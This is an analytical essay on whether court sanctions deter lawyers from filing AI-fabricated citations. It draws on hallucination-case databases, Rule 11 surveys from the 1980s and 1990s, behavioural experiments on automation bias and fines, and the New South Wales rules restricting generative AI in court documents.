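Suppose half of the lawyers caught with fake citations get a reminder that costs them nothing, 40% lose $3,000, and 10% lose $80,000 in fees and clients. The average loss is $9,200, just above the $9,150 that made checking worthwhile in the earlier example. A cautious lawyer who fears the worst outcome will check, but one who assumes it happens only to liars will expect to lose about $1,300 and won't check. Unpredictable penalties therefore work best on people who are already careful.

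Uneven penalties also make it less clear that honesty leads to a lighter sanction. The lawyers in *Johnson* admitted their mistake and were removed from the case, while Hersh evaded the court's questions and paid $2,500. Most cases may favour candour, as Feldman found, but a lawyer deciding what to tell a judge is more likely to remember a few well-known orders than the general pattern. Removing lawyers from a case for five admitted errors also leaves judges less room to impose a harsher penalty on someone who files fifty and lies about them.

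Fixed fines, like those on Oregon's price list, are predictable but cannot easily account for how a lawyer behaved. Artigliere and Hamilton suggest a compromise in which judges would rate a case high, medium or low on four points: the harm, each lawyer's culpability, the lawyer's candour and efforts to put things right, and the need for deterrence. Low to medium ratings would lead to corrections, fees, a written admonition or training, and high ratings to removal, suspension from the court or a referral. Two judges could still rate the same brief differently, but each would have to explain the rating, so lawyers and later judges could see why the ratings differed.

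## Have sanctions reduced the number of fabricated citations?

Nobody can say yet whether sanctions have reduced the number of fabricated citations. Recorded cases rose steeply between 2023 and 2025 while courts were imposing more sanctions, and the quarterly number has fallen somewhat during 2026. Neither trend shows the effect of sanctions, because the number of recorded cases also depends on how much people use AI and how often someone notices an error.

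### What Charlotin's database counts

Nearly all the figures come from Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really an issue (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He includes a decision if the court or tribunal discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The earliest entry, two months older than *Mata*, is from April 2023, when Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais for a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

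Charlotin's database leaves out every error that nobody noticed, and probably most of those that a lawyer corrected before a judge wrote about them. It includes warnings and orders to explain, so an entry isn't necessarily a sanction. Charlotin finds cases through targeted searches, automated extraction and referrals from contributors such as Jesse Schaefer, who is credited with many American cases, and Courtready, which is credited with some from Québec. He says the database covers American cases especially well because court records are easier to get in the United States than elsewhere.

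By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334 cases, about 1,390 of them from 2026. Demir had found 2,203 in October, including 1,264 from 2026. Vaquill, which downloaded the data on 12 October, counted 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 (68%) were American. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. Most of the rest involved experts, judges or prosecutors.

Britain has a similar mix. Lee (2026) attributes 64% of the 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The list is longer than Charlotin's British one partly because it includes suspected and disputed cases. Lee warns against reading the percentages as error rates.

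Charlotin himself doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". According to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, 633,000 civil cases were pending in American federal courts in 2025. Even if every American entry for that year came from one of these cases, fewer than one in a thousand would have an entry. But this shows only that recorded cases are rare, since the entries don't include errors that nobody noticed.

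### How many cases end in a fine

Langham (2026) summarised the American entries as of 27 July 2026 for the Maryland State Bar Association in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*. The percentages are shares of all cases in the period.

| Period | US cases | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers | Fines | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
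| 2024 | 37 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 524 | 308 | 208 | 97 (18.5%) | 59 (11.3%) |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 405 | 256 | 58 (8.7%) | 21 (3.1%) |

The proportion of cases with a fine fell by half in 2026, and the proportion with a referral fell by almost three-quarters, although Langham takes the 2026 figures as a sign that judges have run out of patience. Much of that fall may be due to timing. The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu* case entered the database in November 2025 as an order to explain, and the fines and suspensions came seven months later. In a Colorado case from the same month, the judge fined a lawyer $3,000 and added $25,000 in costs in a later order. Many of the 2026 cases were only weeks old when Langham counted them. A fair comparison would use the 2025 cases as they stood in July 2025.

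Including self-represented litigants makes the share of cases with a fine look low, because judges seldom fine them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports this pattern in New York's state courts. Of the 50 entries that Charlotin dates between 4 and 17 November 2025, 29 concern self-represented litigants, only one of whom had to pay anything ($100). But self-represented litigants made up 59% of the American cases in 2025 and 61% in 2026, so they can't explain why the share of cases with a fine fell.

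Judges fined at most 47% of the lawyers in the 2025 cases and at most 23% of those in the 2026 cases, assuming every fine went to a lawyer. Vaquill's later count, which covers all years, lists a sum of money in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries (27%). The median was $3,000, and some of the sums were cost orders. Even a lawyer whose error ends up in a court decision will therefore probably pay nothing.

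### Why a rising count proves little

The number of recorded cases is roughly

N × e × q

where N is the number of filings drafted with AI, e is the share that still contain an AI error when someone files them, and q is the detection rate. Sanctions are supposed to lower e. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-drafted documents in one year, 4% contain an error and someone notices half of the errors. That produces 200 cases. If the next year brings 30,000 such documents, an error rate of 2% and a detection rate of 60%, the number rises to 360, although lawyers have halved their error rate. I invented these inputs, but the results are close to the 207 American lawyer cases that Vaquill counted for 2025 and the 361 for 2026 up to October.

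AI use has clearly grown. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one purpose at work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, mentions another in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But growth in the number of users can't fully explain the rise in cases, because lawyer cases in 2026 were arriving at more than twice the 2025 rate, and a 54% share cannot double. Each user may well be filing more AI-drafted work, which these surveys don't measure.

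Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* gives the best estimate of AI use in filings. It examined complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four state courts. More than a third of those it examined from Santa Clara County in 2026 showed signs of AI drafting, up from almost none in 2022. Software that detects AI text works poorly on legal writing, which uses a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, which almost certainly involved AI, and on filings from before ChatGPT.

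KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share in San Francisco, excluding debt-collection cases. But complaints usually cite few cases, and fabricated citations mostly appear in briefs, so the share of briefs that involve AI could be quite different.

Detection has probably improved as well, because judges and opposing lawyers learn what to look for from each publicised sanction. A sanction can therefore make lawyers more careful and still temporarily raise the number of detected fabrications.

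Estimating the error rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings and calculating the share of filings with errors. This would include errors that nobody had complained about. Estimating the rate for AI-drafted filings alone would also require a reliable way to identify them, which the Stanford results suggest is still difficult.

### Who catches the errors

No source gives a full breakdown of who notices fabricated citations. Rodriguez found that judges started most of the federal sanctions proceedings, but an opponent may have pointed out the problem first. Opponents noticed the fabricated citations in cases such as *Mata* and *Ayinde*.

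They often miss the errors too. In a California dispute over a pet dog, Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter refusing to share custody of the dog with Munoz's former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing that the cases were fake, then drafted a proposed order that cited them. The trial court adopted it. Torres appealed on the ground that the court had relied on fake cases. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the order.

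ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes this ruling as part of a trend. In *Noland*, another California appeal, the opponents got no compensation because they had not reported the fake citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. The judge held that lawyers must do "a basic cite-check" of the other side's cases, but did not sanction the lawyer because he had not cited any fake cases himself. The Seventh Circuit and a federal court in Mississippi have also criticised lawyers for missing fake citations in their opponents' papers.

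Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. The rules on candour and reasonable inquiry cover what lawyers themselves sign and tell the court. His objection is strong against fines but weaker against denying fees, since a lawyer who did not look for the fake citations did not do the work the fees would reward. The *Torres* result is harder to defend because the client, rather than the two careless lawyers, bore the loss of a valid argument.

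Requiring lawyers to check the other side's citations could still deter fabricated citations more than larger fines would. In the earlier example of a 20-citation brief, raising the detection rate from 30% to 90% cut the loss needed to make checking worthwhile by two-thirds, to roughly the median payment that Vaquill found. But that median covers only the minority of lawyers who paid anything, so judges would also have to impose a penalty nearly every time a fabrication was caught. The client whose lawyer does the extra checking also pays for it, unless the court orders the careless lawyer to reimburse that client.

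Misrepresented authority is harder to catch. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations and asked 14 configurations of AI models to find the errors. In court opinions, the models caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case but only 37% to 61% of those to the wrong page of the right case. They tended to accept a page if it discussed the same topic. A lawyer skimming the other side's brief is likely to make the same mistake.

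### Which lawyers file them, and do they do it again?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers behind filings with AI errors in 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. About half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The errors came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identifiable from the records in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

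These figures show that the sanctions mostly reach lawyers in small and solo practices, but not that those lawyers are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by such practices, so they would make up most of the list even if everyone were equally careless. Large firms also have more people who can catch an error before filing. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and thin support at small firms, and notes that many of the lawyers had not understood that the tools could be wrong. A fine does little to prevent either problem.

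Five of the lawyers appeared in more than one case, accounting for 12 of the 114. Four had two cases each, and William Panichi, a family lawyer, had four within 30 days. A second case is evidence against specific deterrence (the effect on the person punished) only if the lawyer filed the second document after the first penalty. Panichi may well have filed all of his before any judge reacted. The small number of repeat offenders isn't strong evidence that penalties work either, since most of the cases were recent and lawyers who repeat the mistake are counted only if they are caught both times.

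Some lawyers have cited fake cases more than once in the same lawsuit. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the opponent spotted six fake cases in the opening brief. In later papers, the lawyer blamed citation errors and cited more fake cases, for a total of 23. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had filed a corrected brief that also contained fake cases.

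It seems likely that these lawyers were rushed, did not know how to check properly, or asked an AI tool to repair its own errors. They knew that someone was now checking their citations, so they can hardly have expected errors to go unnoticed. A larger fine would probably not have helped much, but requiring someone else to check the corrected version might have.

### The fall in 2026

Robert gives Charlotin's worldwide figures for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Some of this fall will disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions. On 17 May 2026 the database held 1,455 cases. If second-quarter decisions were spread evenly, the November figures imply that courts had issued about 1,630 of the decisions now listed by 17 May, so roughly 175 entered the database late. The fourth-quarter figure is too incomplete to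 interpret, and late entries could also shrink the drop between the second and third quarters.

Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. That fits the late-2026 tests in which the strongest models rarely invented statutes, though Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in the free versions of ChatGPT up to late 2025. Sanctions may have contributed too, but they were already common in 2025, when the number of cases was still rising rapidly.

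The errors may also be shifting to a kind that fewer people notice. A modest penalty gives lawyers more reason to check that a case exists than to read it, so sanctions that reduce fabricated cases could still leave false quotations and wrong descriptions of real ones. The *Farris* and *Fletcher* briefs fit this pattern.

The overall figures are less clear. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were still the most common type up to mid-December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Of Charlotin's 50 entries from November 2025, 39 involved a fabricated case, law or exhibit. An increase in misrepresented authority since then would be hard to detect in any count that relies on someone noticing the errors.

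### Have sanctions failed?

Rodriguez concludes from the growing number of federal cases that Rule 11 sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and some judges agree. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), an opinion article by the law professor Oliver Roberts, makes the same argument.

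They are right that sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing fabricated citations, but there might have been more cases without sanctions. The rise in cases in 2025 doesn't rule that out, for the reasons above. Cases started to fall in 2026, but that doesn't prove sanctions worked, because changes in AI use, the models or detection could explain either trend.

Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants is a better test. Both groups have benefited from better models, but lawyers face much heavier penalties, so their share of the cases should have fallen if the penalties worked. In Langham's figures, lawyers' share of the American cases involving either group was essentially unchanged, at 40% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. AI use also seems to have grown faster among self-represented litigants, which should have lowered the lawyers' share even if the penalties did nothing.

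The test is rough because judges may have started to examine lawyers' filings more closely, and because lawyers and the public use different tools. It also can't show what the first sanctions achieved, because lawyers already knew about *Mata* during the period it covers. Still, it gives no sign that later sanctions made lawyers more careful than people who had little to lose.

A better comparison is between courts with different rules. Federal judges acting on their own initiative must find bad faith before sanctioning a lawyer in New York, but not in neighbouring New Jersey. If lawyers check more where sanctions are easier to impose, random samples of briefs should contain fewer fabricated citations in New Jersey. Oregon's appeals court announced a list of fines in December 2025, so researchers could compare briefs filed there before and after the announcement with briefs filed in a neighbouring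 state over the same months. To study whether fines deter the lawyers who receive them, they could compare those lawyers' later filings with those of lawyers who were only warned for a similar error.

Roberts proposes that Congress require the federal courts' administrative office to publish figures on AI-related sanctions, as it already does for certain sanctions in bankruptcy cases. The figures would replace volunteers' reports with a complete count of sanctions and show whether penalties differ by region. But they wouldn't measure how often errors occur, so they couldn't answer Roberts's question of whether larger sanctions deter them.

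A large enough random sample of briefs could show whether fabricated citations became less common after a penalty was introduced. Suppose 2% of briefs contain a fabricated citation and a new penalty halves that. Researchers would need about 2,300 briefs from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size is practical because software can look up whether the cited cases exist. Checking whether each case supports the argument would take far more of a lawyer's time, so the study would measure fabricated citations much better than misrepresented authority.

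## What do experiments and earlier penalty schemes show about checking?

No court appears to have compared briefs from before and after it began to penalise fabricated citations. The closest precedent is Rule 11, which the rule-makers made much stricter in 1983 and softened in 1993. Researchers asked lawyers and judges about the effects of these changes. Studies of accountability, bonuses, small fines and letters to doctors, all from outside the courts, fill some of the gaps.

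### Ten strict years

Judges rarely used Rule 11 before 1983. Kritzer and Zemans, in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, cite a count of three reported cases with sanctions between 1938 and 1976, against 379 between 1983 and 1989. The 1983 version judged lawyers by what they should have known as well as what they knew. It required judges to sanction violations and had no safe harbor, a period in which lawyers could withdraw a challenged filing without penalty.

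*FJC Directions* (1991), from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, describes how judges used the stricter rule. Its researchers searched 55,328 case files in five districts and estimated that Rule 11 would come up in 2.0% to 3.1% of cases. When judges ruled on a request, they imposed a sanction 20% to 31% of the time. Most sanctions were payments to the opponent, with a median between $1,000 and $3,776 depending on the district. Those medians would be roughly two and a half times as large in today's money, so the typical penalty was probably somewhat heavier than the $3,000 median Vaquill found for AI cases.

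The case files also show that few Rule 11 rulings reached the law reports. The five districts published 66 opinions dealing with Rule 11 from 1983 to 1989, but the files contained 769 rulings from a shorter period. Charlotin's database includes decisions from outside the law reports, but any list of decisions that people happen to find could have a similar gap.

### Did lawyers check more?

In spring 1991 Kritzer, Zemans and the law professor Lawrence Marshall sent questionnaires to 4,496 lawyers who had handled federal cases in at least one of 11 districts, and three-quarters replied. The figures below describe the previous 12 months for the 2,421 respondents who practised in only one of those districts.

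| What happened | Share of lawyers |
|---|---|
| A judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions in one of their cases | 7.7% |
| Someone formally proposed sanctions, but the judge imposed none | 23.3% |
| One side raised Rule 11 with the other, but only outside court | 34.3% |
| They did something differently because of Rule 11, though no opponent or judge had mentioned it | 29.7% |
| They turned away or discouraged a case, mainly because of Rule 11 | 18.3% |

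About four lawyers had changed something unprompted for every one who had been in a case with sanctions. This is good evidence of general deterrence (the effect on people who only hear about a penalty), but weaker evidence of checking, because the question covered dropping a claim, leaving a document unfiled and choosing a state court as well as doing extra research.

Lawyers also reported more changes where sanctions were more common. In the district that includes Chicago, 11.5% had been in a sanctioned case and 39.5% had changed something unprompted. In Montana the figures were 3.7% and 22.5%. Across all 11 districts, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.63. This would fit with lawyers responding to the chance of a penalty, but big-city districts had higher rates of both, and Kritzer and Zemans conclude that factors such as a district's size explain most of the local differences.

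A smaller survey from the same period, in eastern Washington State, included direct questions about checking. It compared 41 lawyers who worked mainly in federal court with 247 who worked mainly in the state courts, which had a similar rule but rarely enforced it.

| | Federal court | State court |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for sanctions that judges granted in 1990 | 29% | 8% |
| Lawyers who did more legal research before filing | 63% | 45% |
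| Lawyers who investigated the facts more before filing | 71% | 49% |
| Lawyers who thought frivolous papers had become rarer | 38% | 49% |

The lawyers who faced more certain penalties said they checked more, but they were less likely to think that the quality of filings had improved. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the answers about filing quality may be the better guide to the rule's effect. Alternatively, the extra checking may have mostly improved filings that were already sound.

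The same survey has some encouraging evidence for the mildest penalty, an informal warning. Federal judges recalled giving lawyers 64 such warnings and thought 59 had worked. State judges thought 19 of 24 had worked. Judges are not neutral about their own warnings, and the survey included only six federal judges. But these lawyers knew that the judge could impose a real sanction next, which is the condition under which Ayres and Braithwaite expect persuasion to work.

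### What judges saw

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed all 751 federal trial judges, and 564 completed the questionnaire. Of the judges who assessed the change in groundless litigation since 1983, 41% said the problem had eased and 43% said it had stayed the same. Asked how well the rule deterred groundless legal claims in complaints, 9% chose "very effective", 37% "moderately effective", 34% "slightly" and 15% "not effective".

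While 23% of judges rated Rule 11 sanctions very effective for managing groundless litigation, 31% said so of informal admonitions and 51% of prompt rulings on motions to dismiss. A prompt ruling removes whatever a party hoped to gain from a groundless claim. For fabricated citations, the equivalent would be a quick order to produce the cases, as in *Mata*. Such an order takes a judge little effort, and a lawyer whose cases are invented cannot comply.

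The strict rule also had side effects. Nearly all the judges said that some requests for sanctions were groundless, and 31% said that many or most were. Half said that a request usually made the opposing lawyers more hostile to each other. Requests over fake cases should cause fewer of these problems, because a database search shows whether a case exists. Accusations that a lawyer misrepresented legal authority could well cause the same problems again.

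### Did the penalties discourage good claims?

Critics of the 1983 rule said it deterred lawyers from filing legitimate lawsuits, above all civil rights claims, which often ask a court to extend the law. The case files partly support this criticism. In four of the five districts, Rule 11 was expected to come up in 5.6% to 6.9% of civil rights cases, against 2.4% to 3.4% of contract cases. But once the issue came up, judges were no harsher on civil rights plaintiffs. They sanctioned those who had lawyers, or the lawyers themselves, in 7% to 26% of rulings, compared with 22% to 33% for everyone else.

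Thomas Willging, a researcher at the Center, read the file of every civil rights case with a sanction in the five districts. He found none in which a judge had punished a good-faith argument for changing the law. The most common reason for a sanction was poor legal research. In a Texas custody dispute, for instance, the court awarded $1,500 because the plaintiff's side had missed an appeals court decision that required her to finish with the state courts first. That failure resembles an unchecked citation because an hour in the library would have prevented it.

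Case files don't include lawsuits that nobody filed, so lawyers know more than judges about the claims Rule 11 deterred. Only 5% of judges thought the rule had impeded the development of the law. But among the federal lawyers in eastern Washington, 23% said that because of the rule they had held back a claim they thought had merit, and 15% said they had refused a case for the same reason. The 18.3% in the larger survey includes lawyers who had advised a client against a suit with some merit. Lawyers tend to see merit in their own cases, but it would be surprising if all of them were wrong.

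Sanctions for fabricated citations should discourage far fewer good claims, and any chilling effect will probably take other forms. A lawyer might give up a useful research tool, as Artigliere and Hamilton fear, or turn away a client who can afford to pursue a small claim only because AI cuts the hours.

### The softer rule of 1993

The 1993 revision of Rule 11 introduced the 21-day safe harbor, let judges decide whether to impose any sanction, and limited sanctions to what deterrence requires. If the strict version had been deterring many groundless filings, such filings should have increased after the revision. Shapard, Cort and colleagues (1995), in *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, asked federal judges and trial lawyers what they had seen.

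| Groundless litigation since the 1993 change | Judges | Defendants' lawyers | Plaintiffs' lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger problem | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| Same | 68% | 53% | 31% |
| Smaller problem | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Never a problem | 3% | 5% | 30% |
| Can't say | 6% | 20% | 27% |

Defendants' lawyers had the most reason to complain about a softer rule, and even they were slightly more likely to report an improvement than a decline. The severity of the penalty therefore seems to have mattered little, at least within the range tried. But the survey came less than two years after the change, when lawyers may still have had the checking habits they formed under the strict rule. Judges can also easily miss a gradual change.

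Two-thirds of the judges told Shapard and colleagues that sanctions should compensate the injured party as well as deter, which would restore one part of the old rule, though only 15% wanted to make full compensation compulsory. Rodriguez's proposal to let judges award fees on their own initiative would partly achieve what the two-thirds wanted.

All of this evidence predates AI. A lawyer who skipped the research in 1991 knew it was missing, but a chatbot's answer can look like finished research even when the cases are invented. The Rule 11 surveys are therefore a better guide to lawyers who know that AI invents cases than to lawyers like Steven Schwartz in *Mata*, who said he did not know.

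### Accountability and trust in machines

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was usually right. Sometimes the aid failed to report a problem or recommended the wrong action, although reliable instruments on the screen showed the true situation. Students missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong recommendations when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for other things, such as their speed, did not have this effect.

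Courts use sanctions to hold lawyers accountable for accuracy, but law firm partners who set deadlines and count billable hours hold the same lawyers accountable for speed every day. The experiment suggests that the partners' demands will not make lawyers check more carefully, however conscientious they are.

The experiment does not show that the court's sanction will be enough. The students knew before they started that someone would hold them to account, and they could check the instruments in front of them in seconds. A lawyer has to open a database and read, and probably won't have to explain anything unless an opponent notices an error.

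### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why people defer to an AI system even when they know that they would do better alone. In their model a person sees the system's answer and either accepts it or works out an answer independently. A correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working independently costs λ in effort. P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the system and the person get it right. Someone who maximises their own payoff accepts the system's answer whenever

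P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

The last term is the size of the distortion. If the effort costs $25 and being right is worth $500 more than being wrong, the person will accept a system up to five percentage points less accurate than they are. A penalty raises β and shrinks the distortion, but no finite penalty removes it as long as effort costs anything.

A bonus can remove it. Suppose the person receives an extra θ for each correct answer reached independently. The condition becomes

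P(AI) ≥ P(H) + (θ × P(H) − λ) / (γ + β)

and the distortion vanishes when θ = λ / P(H). For a person who is right 95% of the time, that is about $26.30 on top of the usual reward. A larger bonus pushes people too far the other way, so that they ignore good advice.

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 Americans recruited online, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 blurred images with help from an AI system. For each image, they saw the system's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p for every correct answer, plus another 3p if they had classified the image themselves. The third earned 3p for every correct answer, plus another 6p if they had classified the image themselves and the system's confidence was low. The maximum earnings were £1.80 in every group.

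| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

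The bonuses clearly changed what people did, but it is much less certain that they improved the answers. Although the paper reports the targeted bonus's overall gain of one percentage point as highly significant, it also reports an effect size of 0.09 standard deviations. In groups of 60 people, an effect that small is normally indistinguishable from chance.

Some participants also admitted gaming the bonus by choosing to solve an image they would otherwise have left to the AI, then entering the answer it had already given them. Gaming explains only part of the rise in the second row, because people who solve more images will also honestly agree with the AI more often. But a law firm that paid for completed citation checklists would run the same risk of gaming. Paying only for checks of the riskiest material, such as quotations and obscure cases, would probably waste less effort, but someone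 would still need to confirm that the checks took place.

The experiment's conditions were very different from a lawyer's. Participants had no source to look up and had to rely on their own eyesight, whereas a lawyer can settle whether a citation is right by reading the case. They also worked for pennies under a tight time limit. Wrong answers earned nothing but weren't fined, so the study tested rewards and not penalties. There seems to be no published experiment yet that fines people for accepting wrong AI output, which would bear most directly on court sanctions.

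### What makes people check AI answers

Most experiments on the use of AI don't measure checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI for tasks. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI's answer, but only six examined whether they verified it. The paper also distinguishes attempting a check from succeeding at one. The Australian lawyer in *JNE24*, who asked Copilot to confirm what Claude had told him, attempted a check and failed.

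None of the 18 studies tested a penalty. They tested changes to what the user sees, and some of those changes worked better than others:

- General warnings did little. Medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice as readily as students who did not see it.
- Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail improved people's detection of errors across three kinds of task.
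- Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, because they made checking cheaper.
- Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete.

Sanctions work partly by informing people, and these results suggest that the content of the information matters. An order that describes how the error arose, for example through an invented quotation attributed to a real case, shows other lawyers what to check, whereas one that says only that AI is unreliable adds another general warning. Blanchard and colleagues caution, however, that the evidence on targeted information is still limited.

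### Certain penalties and small fines

One of the best-known tests of Nagin's view that certainty deters more than severity used a small but almost certain penalty. Judges in Hawaii told people on probation that any failed drug test or missed appointment would mean a few days in jail straight away, instead of a long sentence after many violations. In a randomised trial by Hawken and Kleiman (2009), 21% of people under this regime were arrested for a new crime within a year, against 47% on ordinary probation. A later trial of the same approach in four other states, with about 1,500 people, found no reliable difference in new arrests.

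The second result is a reason to doubt that small, certain penalties will work wherever a court adopts them. Hawaii's programme had a committed judge and close cooperation from the police and probation officers, which may be hard to copy. It also had drug tests, which caught most violations. Courts have no comparable test for misrepresented legal authority, and opponents often miss even citations to fake cases.

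A small fine can also increase the behaviour it penalises. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late pickups rose to roughly twice their earlier rate, and stayed at the higher rate after the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no similar rise at the four centres without a fine.

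Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, and both apply to lawyers. One is that parents may have felt guilty about keeping the teachers waiting until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Judge Clarke worried in *Couvrette* that lawyers who know the fine for citing a fake case would also treat it as a price. The other is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late, and learned from the small fine that the consequences were minor. Canadian lawyers could have learned something similar from the C$100 order in *Hussein*.

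Court sanctions differ from the day-care fine in ways that should make them less likely to backfire. The parents paid quietly with their monthly bill, but a sanctioned lawyer is named in a public order that describes the conduct as a breach of duty, and the next penalty may be a suspension. Lawyers also said that they did more research once judges began to enforce Rule 11. The risk is greatest when a penalty is small, fixed in advance and free of criticism. Oregon's price list makes penalties small and fixed in advance, so it matters that the court keeps explaining, as it has so far, why the conduct was wrong.

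### Letters to doctors

Regulators sometimes try to change professional behaviour by telling people how they compare with their colleagues, without imposing a penalty. Sacarny and colleagues (2018) tested this with Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. They studied the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most quetiapine, an antipsychotic drug that doctors often give to older patients for unapproved uses despite its risks. Half of the doctors received letters saying that they prescribed far more than their peers and that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing. The other half received a letter about an unrelated rule. Over nine months, the doctors who received the comparison letters prescribed about 11% less quetiapine than the others, and the reduction lasted for at least two years.

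The wording or the target of the letters seems to matter, because an earlier trial of Medicare letters to heavy prescribers of controlled drugs such as opioids found no detectable effect. The successful letters also mentioned a review, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from the comparison and how much from fear of an investigation.

For lawyers, the main obstacle is a lack of data. Medicare knows what every doctor prescribes because it pays for the prescriptions, but no court or regulator knows how often each lawyer's citations are wrong. A court could find out part of this by running every brief it receives through software that looks up each cited case. It could then write privately to the lawyers with the most failed lookups, including those whose opponents never noticed an error, before anyone had to impose a sanction. This method would miss lawyers who cite only real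 cases but misstate what they say.

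## Do bans, disclosure rules and automatic checks work better?

Fines, cost orders and suspensions all depend on someone finding an error after the filing. To act earlier, some courts forbid AI for certain documents, and many make filers state that they used AI or that they checked its output. Software can also look for bad citations before a judge reads them. No published study appears to have tested whether any of these measures reduces the number of errors that reach a court, so any comparison with penalties depends on how each one works and whether people comply.

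### The partial ban in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, the highest court in Australia's most populous state, restricts AI more than most courts do. Chief Justice Andrew Bell is "unapologetic" about this, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive gen AI rule*. The court's practice note, reproduced in the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), took effect on 3 February 2025 and sets different rules for each kind of document.

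| Document | May the author use generative AI? |
|---|---|
| Affidavits, witness statements, character references | No, not even to rephrase the evidence, and the document must state that nobody did; preparatory work is exempt |
| Exhibits prepared for those documents | Only with the court's permission, in exceptional cases |
| Expert reports | Only with the court's permission; the expert must identify the AI-assisted parts and normally attach a record of the prompts |
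| Written submissions | Yes, if the author verifies in the text that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant |
| Chronologies, indexes, summaries of documents | Yes |

The rules are strictest for evidence, which is the hardest material to check. Anyone can look up a case cited in a submission, but there is no original source for a witness's memory. A model that tidies a statement can make the witness sound surer than they are, and nobody reading it could tell. A duty to verify doesn't solve that problem, which is the best argument for a ban on AI in evidence. Neilson (2024) reports in *'Not a substitute'* that lawyers who break the ban could be in contempt of court and that the court will exclude the material.

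For submissions, the note works more like a certificate than a ban. It also forbids authors to rely solely on a generative AI tool for verification. The Australian lawyer in *JNE24*, who asked Copilot to confirm Claude's research, would have broken this rule.

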